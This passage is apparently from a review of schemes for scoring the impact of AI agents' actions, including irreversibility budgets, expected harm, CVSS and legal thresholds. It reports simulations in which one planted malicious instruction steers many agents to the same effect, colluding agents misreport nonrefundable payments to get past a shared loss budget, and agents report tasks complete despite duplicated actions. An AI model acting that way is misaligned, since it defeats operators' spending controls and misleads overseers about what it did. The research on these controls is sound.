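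Shi and colleagues chose 0.9 based on their judgement of the setting, since the assistant was placing orders in payment and social apps. They take the maximum rating across the three parts so that a safe rating on one can't cancel a dangerous rating on another, though this also means that an action rated 0.9 on one part scores the same as an action rated 0.9 on all three. They leave out how likely the damage is because they want a limit on the possible damage. For that purpose, scoring too high does little harm beyond extra interruptions.

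Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, multiply instead. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write only for themselves, and they adapt the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that costs $2,000 for each of 500 accounts. The expected harm is $1,000, but the mistake would cost $1 million if it happened. Because an average doesn't show how bad a rare mistake would be, Nagaraj and Lee add a separate limit on extreme losses. They describe their numbers as illustrative and say that fitting them to real data is the main open problem.

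### Charging irreversible losses to a budget

A gate that checks each call separately can let through a combined total that nobody approved. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that receive the same price alert and all buy. Each stays below its own limit, but together they spend far more than the company wanted.

The proposed remedy is for trusted software outside the agent to estimate each call's *residual loss* before the call runs. Residual loss is what the company would still lose after any refund, cancellation or other repair. The software adds this estimate to a shared running total and refuses the call if the total would exceed a budget.

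Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation where the company can tolerate losing $250,000. When the company reverses a purchase, it loses 25% of the value on average, but more than 52% in one case out of twenty. The software therefore counts 52% of each purchase's value against the shared budget. A $15,000 purchase uses up $7,800, so the $250,000 budget covers 32 such purchases. With individual limits alone, the fifty agents exceeded the tolerated loss in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that amount on average. With the shared budget, they never exceeded it.

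This depends on the losses being roughly independent. The alert that makes every agent buy may also make every purchase harder to reverse, for instance because all the buyers want to cancel at once. If the company now recovers only 25%, the 32 purchases lose an average of $11,250 each, or $360,000 in total, while the account still shows just under $250,000. The account's total is wrong because every charge, though reasonable by itself, left out the same event.

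In the simulation, a shift of this size pushed losses over the limit in 59% of runs. Raising prices during the rush helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. When it reacted after a tenth of the rush had passed, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and when it reacted after a fifth, raising prices made no difference.

To test whether agents act alike, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of test tasks. They used a fixed list of words, such as "pay", "refund", "delete" and "send", to identify the calls that affect the outside world, which made up 22% of all tool calls. The effects depended more on the task than on the agent, but this is partly built into the tests, since any agent asked to refund an order should issue a refund. More informatively, when testers planted one malicious instruction where agents with different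 tasks would all read it, an average of 84% of the runs caused the same outside effect. The records support the idea that agents' actions are correlated, but they contain no financial losses, so they can't show how correlated a real company's losses would be.

For purchases, the amount charged against the budget is close to a measurement, because the company can later compare it with the money it got back. For a leaked file or a misleading email, someone has to assign a monetary value, and the budget is only as reliable as that value. When colluding agents in the simulation misreported nonrefundable payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

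Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that rough prices are still useful if they err on the high side. When the charges were too high, the system blocked useful purchases, which its operators would notice. When the charges were half what they should have been, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without warning. Businesses already use similar rules, such as credit limits and spending quotas.

### Agents' reports of their own effects

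Keeping a running total requires knowing what an agent has done, and the agent's own account is unreliable. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated office work in which some requests went wrong. For example, an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer and gets no reply. The charge may have failed, gone through, or still be in progress. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

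The simulator kept its own ledger of every effect. In the main experiment, which used nine language models, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicated action. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes. In 80% of them, it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to check.

Many of these agents could not have known about the duplicate. In some episodes, the network delivered a request twice and returned an ordinary confirmation. In others, the agent checked for the first charge, found nothing, and retried before the first request arrived. The 90% also applies only to episodes with a duplicate, most of which followed a fault that the simulator had deliberately introduced. The result shows that an agent's report can differ from its actual effects in exactly the cases where an accurate impact score matters, but it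 is not evidence that agents lie or that 90% of ordinary reports are wrong.

A simple fix is to attach a unique code to each request so that the service can detect and ignore repeats. When every service accepted these codes, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

The ledger comes closer to objective measurement than the other schemes because it records what happened, and anyone can count duplicates without deciding how much each one matters. This also means that a second "Lunch is at noon." message and a second $200,000 payment each count as one duplicate. A count is enough for Li, who only needs to know whether each required action happened exactly once.

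### Single scores, lists of harms and legal thresholds

Security engineers have ranked flaws in software by a single number for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams called FIRST maintains, runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, and these ratings are worth 0, 0.22 and 0.56. If the damage stays within one component, the impact part of the score is

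Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The analyst then adds up to 3.9 points for how easy the flaw is to exploit. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily read all the data on a server, but do nothing else, scores 7.5. A flaw that only lets them shut the server down also scores 7.5, because the formula gives the three kinds of damage equal weight. A flaw that allows both scores 9.1.

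The committee behind the standard chose the value 0.56 without deriving it from an experiment. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different flaws. The basic score is the same whether the server belongs to a hospital or a pen shop, although each organisation can adjust it. CVSS is still useful because security teams mostly need to decide which flaws to fix first, and shared rules give them roughly the same order.

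The alternative is to score each kind of harm separately. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest using a list, or vector, of charges when money, lost data, downtime and legal trouble have no common unit. The company might then allow its agents to lose up to $250,000, 100 customer records and two hours of service per day. This avoids setting a dollar price for a record, but it doesn't always show which of two actions is worse. If one action loses $30,000 and no records, and another loses $5,000 and 40 records, neither is worse in every respect.

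Nagaraj and Lee measure risk as the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the agent acceptable, rather than as a number or a list of harms. A manager can use this without converting every harm into dollars, but someone still has to make a value judgement about what counts as acceptable.

Lawmakers have used fixed thresholds. Under California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, certain dangers from advanced AI count as "catastrophic risks" if they could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed the same year set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion. At these thresholds, each person killed or seriously injured corresponds to $20 million in property damage under the California law and $10 million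 under that version of the New York bill.

Investigators can count victims and dollars after a disaster, so these quantities are more objective than a rating of "high", although setting the threshold at 50 or 100 victims is a political choice. Such a threshold helps little with ordinary actions. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither of California's conditions, and deleting a customer folder falls far below them. But the law only has to identify extreme cases, so it doesn't need to rank the rest.

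### Scores for the folder and the email

Action B, deleting the only copy of a customer folder, and action C, emailing "Contract approved" to a supplier, get the same rating under most of these schemes. Both are R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's classes, B because it permanently destroys something and C because it tells an outsider something. Kovalenko and Redchych would call both destructive. In POLAR, an expert would presumably give both a 0. Shi and colleagues list sending an email and deleting logs as examples of maximum irreversibility. Their score is the maximum of three parts, so both actions would get the highest score.

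Residual loss gives different answers. The table compares it with the reversibility classes, using invented amounts.

| Action | Class | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of the customer's records, which cost $40,000 to rebuild | R4 | $40,000 |
| Delete the only copy of some old screenshots | R4 | $0 |
| Delete the records after saving a copy that the agent can restore | R1 | $0 |
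| Send a false "Contract approved", after which the supplier buys $100,000 of steel and resells it for $70,000 | R4 | $30,000 |
| Send a true "Contract approved" | R4 | $0 |
| Order $500,000 of steel, with the right to cancel for 10% | R2 | $50,000 |

The two schemes differ most on the last two rows. Under the class scheme, the true email is more serious than the steel order, and an agent should never send it without approval. Yet the email's residual loss is zero, while the steel order's is the largest in the table. An operator who used only the classes would spend time approving harmless emails, but using only the losses would require knowing whether the contract was approved before estimating the email's loss.

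The comparison between B and C also depends on the price of steel. If the supplier could resell its steel for only $50,000, the false email would cost $50,000 and rank above the deletion, even though neither action had changed. The class avoids this problem because it ignores the amounts.

A charge set at the 95th percentile of possible losses, as in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, can also leave out unlikely losses. Suppose the supplier has only a 4% chance of buying the steel before someone corrects the false email. The loss is then zero in 96% of cases, so the charge is zero. A thousand such emails to different suppliers would add nothing to the account, but their total loss would average $1.2 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that this type of charge has a known fault when losses are combined, and mention *expected shortfall* as an alternative. This is the average loss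 in the worst 5% of cases, which is $24,000 for one of these emails.
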